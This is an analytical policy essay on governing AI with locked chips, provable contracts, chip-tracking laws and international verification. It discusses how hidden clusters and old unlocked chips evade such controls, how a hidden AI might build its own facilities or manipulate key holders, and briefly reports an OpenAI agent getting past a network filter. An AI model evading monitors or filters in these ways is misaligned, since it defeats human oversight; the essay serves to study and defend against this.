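So far the stock of unlocked chips has only shrunk, but a chip factory could add to it by leaving out the lock. Baker and colleagues therefore point out that locked chips can guard against hidden data centres only after somebody has done the less technical work of tracking down the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. Locks can't do that work because they affect only the chips that have them.

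Chip factories are comparatively easy to find, since they are large and depend on specialised suppliers. A chip manufacturing specialist also told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally notice a change to a chip's design, because such changes need several approvals. This protects against a rogue employee, but it is less useful if the company's management or its government wants the lock left out.

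Clusters of older chips are harder to detect. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would therefore need about 11 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories use. If better software triples the work a chip can do each year (a = 3) and old chips get the full benefit, those 10,000 would in four years do the work of 810,000 today, nearly half of OpenAI's whole supply at the end of 2025.

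Baker and colleagues list many ways to search for hidden computing clusters. Satellites can detect a site's waste heat in infrared, and suppliers can report who buys cooling equipment. Auditors can question implausible spending, such as a billion dollars on computing for weather forecasts. Inspectors can compare a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. Each method has gaps. An owner might put the cluster underground or under water, or divide it among many small sites and train a model across all of them.

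They have more confidence in tracking chips from factory to scrapyard by checking the location of a random sample, which would work even for small sites. Chips sold before the checks began are a problem because someone would have to trace them all afterwards. Insiders are another source of information. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and it would be hard to ensure that nobody on a secret project of that size talked. However, as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know.

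These searches resemble ordinary law enforcement and intelligence work. They depend on informants, inspectors and records, which the 2023 proposal was supposed to make less necessary. They would also need to continue as long as unlocked chips were useful.

### Guarding the action instead of the computation

Omohundro concedes that people with free access to untracked machines will be able to run and modify whatever models they like. But he argues that harm generally comes from what a model does "in the physical and social world", not from running it. An AI on an unlocked chip still has to act through something, such as a laboratory machine, a drone, a network or a person. If these reject dangerous requests, it matters less which chip the AI runs on.

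His first suggestion is a record of where each model and each piece of AI-generated content came from. A cloud company could hash every model on its servers and sign a record of each hash. A website would recompute the hash and compare it with the record before accepting the model or its output. Camera makers already do something similar for photographs. Email providers and social media could refuse AI-generated material without a valid record, and drone and robot makers could prevent any AI without one from controlling their machines.

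This helps people trace a harmful model to its source and hold someone liable. It doesn't stop a model with a good record from doing harm. A model on an unlocked machine can also omit the record and pass its text off as a person's. The website would then have to work out that a machine wrote the text, which it can't do from a hash.

The stronger version puts a provable contract between the AI and anything it tries to use. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect every sensitive device this way. They also suggest a version of key erasure for laboratories, which would destroy dangerous chemicals or biological samples when sensors detected an intruder. Because people now give some AI systems almost unrestricted access, Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether someone could write a formal specification of the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that each program should have access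 only to what it needs for its job.

In an online discussion of the paper, Omohundro said he expected the first contracts to be machine-readable versions of rules that people already follow, such as the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. That is a sensible place to start because many of these rules concern things a sensor can measure, such as air pressure or whether a door is shut, and regulators have already debated what the rules should require.

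Guarding machines has an advantage over guarding chips, because better software lets an old chip do more AI work each year but does not make an old DNA synthesiser produce more DNA. For such machines a is close to 1, so if owners retire a fifth of the unguarded ones each year, only 41 per cent of their capacity is left after four years. Time therefore helps the defenders by reducing how much the unguarded machines can produce, though AI could still help somebody put the remaining ones to worse use.

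Gates can be badly designed or badly run. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. The internet filter that an OpenAI agent got past in September 2026 was a network gate that had not been formally verified. A verified filter might have stopped the agent, but only if its specification covered the route the agent found.

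### The virus plot, gate by gate

Tegmark and Omohundro say that provably safe infrastructure could stop their imagined bioterrorists at every stage. Whether it could stop them depends on how much they can do with an unlocked computer.

| Gate | What it checks | If the group has an unlocked computer |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | The molecule is safe for people | Avoidable: the group runs its own software |
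| Data-centre GPUs | The AI program has a safety certificate | Avoidable: the group doesn't use a data centre |
| GPU factories | Every chip sold contains the check | Avoidable: the group has an older chip |
| DNA synthesiser | The DNA is safe to make | Still works on machines that have the gate |
| Drone | The flight is safe | Still works on drones that have the gate |
| Media platform | The account belongs to a human | Partly works, but a person can post for the AI |

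The first three gates all restrict computation, and one old computer gets around all of them, so counting gates is misleading. If six independent gates each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in a million would get through. With the first three bypassed and the last operating only after the attack, the remaining two would let through one attempt in 100. Even that assumes the two are independent, and a group with the skill to avoid one may well be able to avoid the other.

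The DNA synthesiser is the most valuable gate, because a design can't infect anybody until it is made. The proposal can be compared with existing practice here, since companies that sell synthetic DNA have screened orders for years. They compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting it. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from suppliers that screen. Buyers without federal funding had no such duty. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

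A locked synthesiser would improve on this by applying the rule to every buyer, including one who didn't want to comply. It could also enforce a formal specification, such as "No stretch of 50 letters in this order appears on the list", which a small program can check directly without searching for a proof.

But this rule is much weaker than "safe for people". The genetic code has 61 three-letter words for the 20 amino acids that make up proteins, or about three for each. A protein of 100 amino acids therefore has about 3^100, or 5 × 10^47, possible DNA sequences, which is too many to list. The synthesiser could translate the DNA and compare proteins instead, but it would miss a protein that somebody had altered while keeping its harmful function. It would also miss a dangerous sequence that a customer had divided among several suppliers, unless the suppliers shared their records. Biologists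 would have to keep updating the list, and a proof checker can't determine what they should add.

Tegmark and Omohundro's list also leaves a gap in the middle of the plot. In the original scenario, the laboratory has to put the DNA into the virus's protein shell. The list has no gate for that step, perhaps because people do much of this work by hand with ordinary equipment. Their call to lock down biohazard laboratories would cover some places where the step might happen, but the group in the story hires a chemistry laboratory.

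The drone gate can enforce rules about where a drone flies because it can measure the drone's position and height, but it can't easily detect what is in the tank. A map of forbidden areas would help keep a crop-spraying drone away from a stadium, but somebody could build a drone from hobby parts or carry the tank there on foot. On the media platforms, proof that an account belongs to a human doesn't show who wrote the message, since a member of the group can copy out whatever the AI composes.

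So the claim that the infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage is too strong. One good gate at the synthesiser would still be worth having, and it doesn't depend on locking any AI chips.

### People, and facilities an AI builds for itself

Old equipment is the simplest way around the gates, but it eventually wears out. People are a harder problem because no device screens the arguments they hear, and few would want one that did. Tegmark and Omohundro would take critical decisions away from small groups that an AGI could manipulate, but most of what happens in the world still depends on people who can be persuaded. An AI on an unlocked computer could hire a technician, pose as a customer or convince an official that a restriction was unnecessary.

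A critic in the online discussion raised the more extreme possibility that an AI trying to take over could avoid guarded infrastructure by building its own in a hidden place, starting with a few robots and letting its factories make more factories. Guards on existing synthesisers and drones would then be irrelevant. This is well beyond what any AI could do in late 2026, and the early stages would require materials and power that somebody might notice. But the proposal is meant to cope with systems much more capable than people, so the possibility can't be dismissed.

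Omohundro called the danger of a hidden, unaligned AI potentially huge. He wrote that he had designs for a peaceful and abundant end state, but that they required all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He thought the risk would be highest before that state was reached. In the same discussion, he agreed that replacing present technology with provably safe versions might involve great hardship and loss of life, partly because older systems would be open to attack during the transition.

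This candid answer undoes much of his reply about actions. Guarding synthesisers and drones was meant to spare people from controlling every computer. If the scheme is secure only when every AI is inside one infrastructure, somebody still has to find the unlocked computers.

His tentative solution is a large network of sensors. Each would watch for a precisely defined sign of a hidden AI and carry a proof that it reports nothing else, so people could accept it without giving up their privacy. He admitted that he did not yet understand how this would play out. The proof would cover what a sensor transmits, but somebody would first have to specify what a hidden AI looks like from outside, and an 11-megawatt cluster in a disguised building may look like any other factory. Whoever installed the sensors would also need the authority to go in and switch off the machines they detected.

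## Who would order the chips to be locked, and who would set the rules

The authority to set the rules would have to come from the law, and so would the requirement to lock the chips. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would be mandated" to stop it running code without a proof, although they write that compliance would not depend on fear of a court. A legislature would therefore have to act before any chips were locked. Somebody would also have to write the standard, make chipmakers obey it and correct its errors.

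### The drug-approval model

Tegmark and Omohundro take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to satisfy government-appointed experts that the drug meets certain safety standards. They would require the same of anyone who wants to deploy a potentially harmful AI. They expect this to make companies invest heavily in AI safety, as the FDA's rules made drug companies invest in clinical trials.

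The difference they emphasise is that enforcement would be automatic, but the AI mandate would also differ in who must obey. The FDA regulates the company that makes the drug, while the AI mandate would fall on chipmakers, whose products other people use, as if the law required every syringe to reject unapproved drugs. This makes enforcement easier. Anyone can copy and alter an AI model, but only a few companies design the leading AI chips, and a regulator can buy one of their chips and test whether it runs a program without a proof. The law would still rely on fear of punishment, but it would only have to deter a small number of companies with a lot to lose.

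The comparison with drug approval is weaker for how decisions are made. FDA experts use trial evidence to weigh each drug's benefits against its side effects, and they can withdraw a drug if it harms patients. A proof checker can't make those judgements, so people would have to build them into a general standard before seeing most of the AI systems it would apply to. Tegmark and Omohundro say that society would agree on the standards. For drugs, that takes a statute, an agency and courts that hear complaints about the agency, and AI would presumably need all three.

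The law would also have to define "sufficiently powerful". Because better software lets weaker chips run more capable models, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

### Whether anyone would adopt the lock unforced

The 2023 paper also calls for a "global industry standard", and companies adopt many standards without a law. A firm that makes phone chargers gains by using the common plug, since its chargers then fit more phones. Buyers also like security features that protect their own data, such as the "secure enclaves" that Apple builds into its products. A lock that limits what owners can run is harder to sell, because its drawbacks fall on them and most of the protection goes to other people.

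Suppose 100 AI companies could each adopt the lock for $1 billion a year, and each lock reduced the expected damage from AI by $5 billion a year, with the savings spread evenly over all 100. A company that adopted it alone would spend $1 billion to save itself $50 million. If all of them adopted it, each would spend $1 billion and save $5 billion, but no company would have a reason to go first, or to join in once the others had.

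Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this problem. They hope that networks of provable contracts will make people bear the costs they impose on others, and so "completely eliminate social dilemmas" of this kind. That may be true of companies already in the network, but the contracts can't solve the social dilemma of whether to join it.

Chipmakers have sometimes restricted their own products for business reasons. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying up cards that it wanted gamers to have. Nvidia soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by the middle of 2022 miners had software that restored the full speed.

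The history of Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, suggests that companies act more under the threat of a law than on their own initiative. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued in a blog post that building kill switches and back doors into chips would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The tool Nvidia announced that December was voluntary and could only send data out, not shut a chip down, as the Hungarian technology site HWSW notes in *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát*. Nvidia made it compulsory for some overseas cloud companies almost a year later, in the same week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about smuggled chips, as CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said it wanted to combat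 smuggling, which may well be part of the reason, but the timing gives little support to the idea that chipmakers would adopt a much stricter lock unprompted.

### Why damages are not enough

A legislature could make AI companies liable for the harm they cause instead of requiring locked chips. In his 2025 essay, Omohundro accepts the usual economic argument that companies pursue profit within the law, so they will spend money on safety if unsafe products cost them more in court. He considers liability law workable for present AI, though lawsuits can take years and untrained jurors can be unpredictable.

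Omohundro expects legal restraint to fail for AGI, which could hide where it came from. Poor computer security makes the problem worse. He gives the example of a self-driving car whose AI complies with every regulation. Someone who breaks into its control system could use the car as a weapon. The company that built the AI may have done nothing wrong, and nobody may ever find the attacker.

The threat of being sued can give a company too little incentive to prevent an AI disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a precaution would cut its probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society. But if the company responsible can pay at most the $100 billion it owns, and investigators have a 10 per cent chance of tracing the disaster to it, the precaution is worth only 1 per cent of 10 per cent of $100 billion, or $100 million, to the company.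 It would therefore refuse to spend $200 million on the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit would give it no incentive to prevent a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing frontier AI, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if the groups won, the order would bind only those five companies, not people who had downloaded a model someone else made.

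Omohundro nevertheless says that integrating provable contracts with the legal system is essential, though he expects it to be difficult. He bases this partly on experience with smart contracts. Their programmers have to specify what should happen in every situation, and people have lost money when the programmers made mistakes. Legal scholars and courts have since been working out how ordinary contract law applies to these programs. A provable contract is more flexible, because it states a constraint and leaves the choice of action open. But somebody would still have to decide whether the constraint matched what the parties had agreed to, and who should pay when a faulty sensor made a contract approve the wrong thing.

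Omohundro suggests that organisations like NIST, the US government's standards institute, could write the contracts for security and correctness and share them widely. AI tools would help translate existing manuals into formal language. He notes that formal versions are usually 4 to 10 times as long as the originals, so a 100-page laboratory safety manual might become 400 to 1,000 pages that officials would have to check. NIST is a sensible choice for rules that few people dispute, such as "this program never reads another program's memory", but it isn't a regulator and has no mandate to decide how much help with virology an AI may give.

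### The laws as they stood in December 2026

The closest thing to a chip mandate in the United States was the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop people smuggling advanced AI chips to China. A House of Representatives committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, according to the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the chips had gone to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic visits by auditors would count. Another option is a chip that signals its location whenever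 it comes online. MIT Technology Review considers this the hardest to evade, according to the Argentine news site Infobae in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), and the policy centre CSET found that it was also the cheapest.

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act said it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, accepted some of their existing security practices, and let the Commerce Department waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, makes the good point that periodic audits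 are easy to defeat unless they are random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the chips first.

On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a Bloomberg story based partly on unnamed sources. The three bills had not yet become law but were likely to, because Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Even if the Chip Security Act passed that month, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the act's requirement, 31 months after the bill was introduced.

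The table shows the stages other measures had reached. It draws on Eastland, a Reuters explainer in The Standard (*Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*), and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Measure | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 | Would a chip refuse to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad | Approved for the defence bill | No |
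| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months | Approved for the defence bill | No |
| Match Act | Pressure on allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | Approved for the defence bill | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power to regulate the renting of American chips in foreign data centres | Proposed | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports of safety incidents, and audits of AI that helps to build new AI | Under revision | No |
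| Bill planned by Representative Bill Foster | A licence that each advanced chip verifies before connecting | Promised for 2027 | Yes, without a licence |

Foster is an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips. Reuters reported that his original plan would have told regulators to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored, includes only the tracking. His party won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, so a stricter bill may have better prospects in 2027, though a president could still veto it.

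These measures fall far short of the mandate in the 2023 paper because none of them would require a proof about what a chip runs. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, not chips in American data centres. Foster's licence would go further, but export licences concern who has a chip and where it is.

### What the industry objected to

The industry opposed even the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Freedom Bunker recounts that, according to former staff who spoke to the news site Semafor, Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the results would be easy to fake. Its lobbyists added that tracking would make chips more vulnerable to hackers.

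The claim about feasibility now looks weak. Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. But Nvidia's own tool already estimated which country a chip was in. The warning about fake locations is more reasonable, since an owner with a fast private link can falsify the results of the timing tests that such tools rely on.

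Trade groups also argued that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and hand more of the market to Chinese chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. This objection seems to matter most for a real lock. Customers may accept a chip that reports its country, but one that blocks most of today's AI would be much harder to sell abroad while any competitor offered a chip without the restriction.

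### Votes, keys and appeals

Any rule broad enough to restrain AI will contain mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro would correct them through provable meta-contracts, which govern how other contracts are created and changed. These would set a voting procedure, though they don't specify who would vote. The meta-contracts might also require every contract to obey local laws, and at the highest level they might encode basic human values.

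A chip can check a digital signature, though it can't recognise a voter. Suppose nine organisations each hold a key, and a chip accepts a new rule only if at least k of them sign it. Somebody would have to corrupt k key holders to impose a bad rule, and 10 − k to block a necessary repair.

| Signatures required | Key holders needed to impose a bad rule | Key holders needed to block a good one |
|---|---|---|
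| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The last two numbers always add up to 10, so making the rules harder to corrupt also makes them easier to freeze. If all nine have to sign, losing one key stops anyone from ever changing the rules again.

Different decisions could require different numbers of signatures. For example, three might be enough to suspend a dangerous program for a month, while seven might be required to approve a new category of programs. This would allow a fast response to an emergency, but three corrupt key holders could shut down a competitor's business for a month and then renew the suspension.

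The voting rules also have to cover the chip's firmware, because a chipmaker that can sign updates alone can replace the code that counts the votes. A meta-contract can count signatures but can't detect whether someone signed under threat. Nine key holders would also be the kind of small group that Tegmark and Omohundro expect an AGI to bribe or blackmail. An outside body would have to appoint them, investigate them and replace any who had been compromised, and it would need a statute to give it those powers.

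Appeals raise a similar difficulty. A drug company that disagrees with the FDA can take the agency to court, and the court can order it to reconsider. A developer whose program a chip has refused may lack a proof, but a judge could also find that the rule was badly written or that the key holders were wrong to deny an exemption. That judgment would have no effect on the chip until enough key holders signed the change, so the law would have to give courts power over the key holders.

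Under ordinary law, people can also break a rule and justify doing so afterwards. A driver who speeds to hospital with a dying passenger may escape punishment. During an epidemic, researchers might urgently need a program that models how a virus enters human cells, and a rule against designing viruses might block it. If the rule were only a law, they could run the program and explain themselves to a court, but a locked chip would make them wait for the signatures.

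### Captured rules and frozen rules

Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn of regulatory capture. Nvidia lobbied hard over American chip policy in 2025 and 2026, when much less was at stake. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed another chip bill from the defence package, according to Eastland. In January 2026 officials were drafting conditions for exports to China, including a duty to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia pressed to raise the threshold to tens of thousands, and its top lawyer told officials on a call that President Trump wanted the matter to "go fast", according to Freedom Bunker's summary of the Semafor report. The Commerce Department's export bureau replied that it routinely works with companies on such conditions and that four departments approve the final versions.

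When Huang resigned that November in a scandal over his links to a customer suspected of smuggling, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it reinstated him after 11 days, as Lau and colleagues recount. (The customer, Megaspeed, says it complies with export laws.) The industry's influence had limits, since congressional leaders of both parties later approved restrictions it had opposed for more than a year. But an export condition affects one company's sales in one market, while the rule on a locked chip would decide which AI companies could operate at all, so those companies would have far more reason to influence it. A large developer could press for a standard that its own software met and its competitors' didn't. A government could use the same keys to forbid programs it found politically inconvenient.

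One response is to fix the rules permanently so that nobody can corrupt them later, but then nobody can correct mistakes in them either. In 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake in the code of the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about a third of its money. The code had run as written, so the withdrawal broke none of the contract's rules. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the shared record and return the money, while a minority refused and carried on with the original. The majority could do this because they were free to choose what software their computers ran, and the owners of locked chips would not be.

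Permanent rules make sense for a few narrow matters, such as forbidding any program to alter the proof checker. A permanent rule about dangerous AI would be a bad idea, because it would rest on what people understood about AI in the year it was written. If it were too weak, every chip would go on accepting dangerous programs, and if it were too strict, chips would keep blocking useful ones. Rules about dangerous AI therefore have to be changeable, and the best-tested protections against capture are familiar ones such as published rules, written reasons, elections and independent courts. These are slow and imperfect, but they at least let people remove an official who abuses the keys.

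### Aguirre's plan and Tegmark's later position

Anthony Aguirre, who first suggested that chips should need a steady supply of tokens, later proposed combining hardware controls with law. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for legal limits on AI computation of 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations per second to run one. A computer running at the maximum speed would reach the training limit in about 116 days. Governments would require chipmakers to build the means of enforcement into their chips, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running. Aguirre would also impose strict liability for AI systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

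Limits on computation have a practical advantage over the 2023 scheme, because a regulator can set them without a formal specification of safety. The two halves of the plan also support each other. Omohundro thinks that liability law will fail once an AGI can hide its origins. If the limits prevented anyone from building such an AGI, the courts would only have to deal with weaker systems. But the limits would become less strict as training methods improved. If better methods tripled each year what developers could do with one operation, a model trained with 10^27 operations two years later would be equivalent to one trained with 9 × 10^27 at the start. Legislators or regulators would have to keep lowering the limits, and AI companies would lobby against every reduction.

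Tegmark has also continued to call for binding law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which he leads, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. In 2023 he and Omohundro had wanted a machine to check a proof of safety. The statement leaves the judgement to scientists and the public, and a government would have to enforce the ban. The two positions are compatible, since a proof might persuade the scientists and governments might use locked chips for enforcement, but the ban could start before either existed.

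Peter McCluskey, a blogger who reviewed the 2023 paper soon after it appeared, thought its strategy might work if the world coordinated to require it. That seems fair, but such coordination would be hard to achieve. By December 2026, one country had spent 19 months on a bill that would mostly help it find out where its exported chips had gone, and the bill was still not law.

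## Whether rival states could rely on locked chips instead of a treaty

An American law can't make a chip factory in China fit locks, and neither government wants to hold back its own AI companies while the other's go ahead. Suppose each government ranks the possible outcomes this way, from best to worst: it races while its rival holds back, both hold back, both race, and it holds back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. A treaty could change this, but only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it. Locked chips might provide that assurance directly and perhaps make the treaty unnecessary.

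### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

The best argument for relying on locked chips is that officials can check a proof without trusting its author. Two rival states could adopt the same formal rule and each write its own proof checker. American officials could then check a Chinese laboratory's proof without trusting the laboratory, and Chinese officials could do the same with American proofs. If no powerful chip in either country would run a program without such a proof, each government could hold back on condition that the other's chips were locked too, so neither would risk holding back alone.

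Using chips to verify compliance might also expose fewer secrets than using inspectors. Petrie and colleagues point out that checking a state's AI work by present methods would require so much openness that it could endanger that state's national security and help rivals copy its technology. A neutral inspector could limit the exposure by reporting only whether each side had complied, but the major powers would struggle to find one they all trusted. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG, the rule-checking processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, to replace the inspector.

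Suppose the agreed limit is 10^26 operations per training run, and an American company has used 6 × 10^25. Its chips could sign a statement that the total was below the limit. Chinese officials would learn that the company had complied, but not the exact total, the training data or the model's design. A human inspector who read the training records would learn all three.

The same hardware could enforce agreements as well as check them. Chips could block a very large training run until several states had approved it. A leading state could also put its best model on locked chips in a rival's country. The rival could use the model in private but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the owner couldn't withdraw it. That might reassure a government that feared falling hopelessly behind.

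### A device that both sides would trust

Rival states could rely on locked chips only if each side trusted the device itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how to build that trust. States could jointly review an existing security design and then adopt it, but a suspicious government might still worry that the reviewers had missed a subtle weakness. For example, people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. States could instead develop a new design together and justify every choice to each other.

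If the two sides can't work together that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor from the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor then couldn't let forbidden work through unless the other had the same back door. The two sides would still have to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps by putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be practical if the second processor raised the overhead from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

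Fitting each device with two processors, one designed by each side, protects well against cheating but may make sabotage easier, because either processor can stop the device. If one side secretly designed its processor to disagree with the other on a certain date, every device containing it would lock on that date.

Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, the factory's machines would make only the approved design unless a representative of an international body authorised a change. Each major bloc would keep somebody on site, and the devices would go to randomly chosen testing facilities that the manufacturer didn't run. Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. This would give them a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one altered device if there were 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100.

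Inspections would continue after the devices left the factory. An international registry would list flexHEG devices, powerful chips without flexHEG, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each. Aarne and Petrie say states could do without a registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if nobody had to worry about chips without the lock. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on flexHEG for anything serious.

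The participating states would also need an international body and a common standard before the system could work. They would have to agree on which chips are powerful enough to need the lock, how large a cluster of unlocked chips anyone may own, and what counts as a data centre. Aarne and Petrie expect that states could exempt gaming cards, and they cite American export controls as evidence that a workable definition of an AI chip is possible. States would have to renegotiate these limits as technology changed.

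Aarne and Petrie use "international governance" broadly, to include informal arrangements, so they don't insist on a formal treaty. But a common standard, an inspectorate and a negotiated list of restricted goods are most of what an arms-control treaty contains. FlexHEG could make such a treaty much easier to verify, but states would still have to negotiate it.

### Trusted results from untrusted countries

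Omohundro claims that provable contracts can extract trusted results from untrusted countries, which seems to avoid the need for negotiation. For example, an American electricity company might ask a Chinese AI for a program to control part of its grid. The company sends a formal specification, and the AI returns a program with a proof that it meets the specification. The company then checks the proof on its own computer. If the proof is valid, the company can use the program safely, provided the specification rules out everything the company fears. Omohundro acknowledges that the hardware that checks and uses the result must still be secure.

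He adds that certificates could also show that somebody ran a program correctly, searched a database properly or trained a model on a particular dataset. Some certificates use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. A Chinese company could use one to prove that a certain model had produced an answer, without disclosing the model's weights.

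Requiring proof that a program is safe before running it would be very useful for trade between countries that distrust each other, but it protects only those who accept the program. A Chinese data centre could write a provably safe program for another country's electricity grid and, on the same day, run an unverified AI to look for weaknesses in that grid, without making the proof any less valid.

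A certificate supports a statement of this form:

*This run obeyed the rule.*

A government that is deciding whether to hold back its own AI needs to know something much broader:

*Every run on every powerful computer in the other country obeyed the rule.*

Certificates for individual runs can't establish that a country has done no forbidden runs, because nobody would request a certificate for a forbidden one. Somebody would have to know how many chips the country had and account for all of their time. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and its certificates cover the work of 9,500, nobody can tell from them what the other 500 did. Omohundro's method could help a state show that its declared work follows the rules, but it can't replace an agreement about undeclared work.

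### Plans that rely more on people

Other researchers start from the agreement and ask how states could verify it. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared AI work happened as claimed and that the resulting models have the required properties. They must also account for all the work done in known data centres and check that there are no secret ones.

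Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually address all four parts. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use outside devices, which either copy the traffic between chips or measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. States could begin using these three fairly soon because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip and device layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

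With several layers, each one can be less reliable. If each independently had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.6^6), and the three that rely on people would have a 78 per cent chance. The true figures would probably be lower because the layers can fail together. For example, a state that can intimidate whistleblowers can also tell its staff what to say in interviews.

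*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training across many small data centres, that methods improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses. It concludes that states couldn't yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

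Under one proposed scheme, states would install simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and build a special data centre that both sides had checked thoroughly. The special data centre might, for example, repeat a sample of the work recorded elsewhere and report only whether it matched what the state had declared. This seems more practical than making every AI chip trustworthy, since the two sides would have to closely examine only one site and some simple devices.

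The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a complete treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. The ban starts at a thousandth of Anthony Aguirre's proposed limit and would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades.

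Such a low limit is hard to verify. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the layers might miss a run of this size. Even the 500 unaccounted-for chips in the earlier example could complete it in two months.

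MIRI's draft also restricts research, including work on AI algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer. These restrictions are the draft's most intrusive part, but they address a problem that limits on computation can't solve alone, since better methods let developers achieve more each year within the same limit. A chip that counts operations can't detect a researcher working out a better algorithm on paper. Scher and colleagues would therefore rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers.

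| Plan | What it would verify | How soon | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG between states (Aarne and Petrie) | Locked chips obey agreed rules | After new chips replace old ones, late 2028 at the earliest even if work had begun in 2025 | Watch factories, inspect random devices, gather intelligence |
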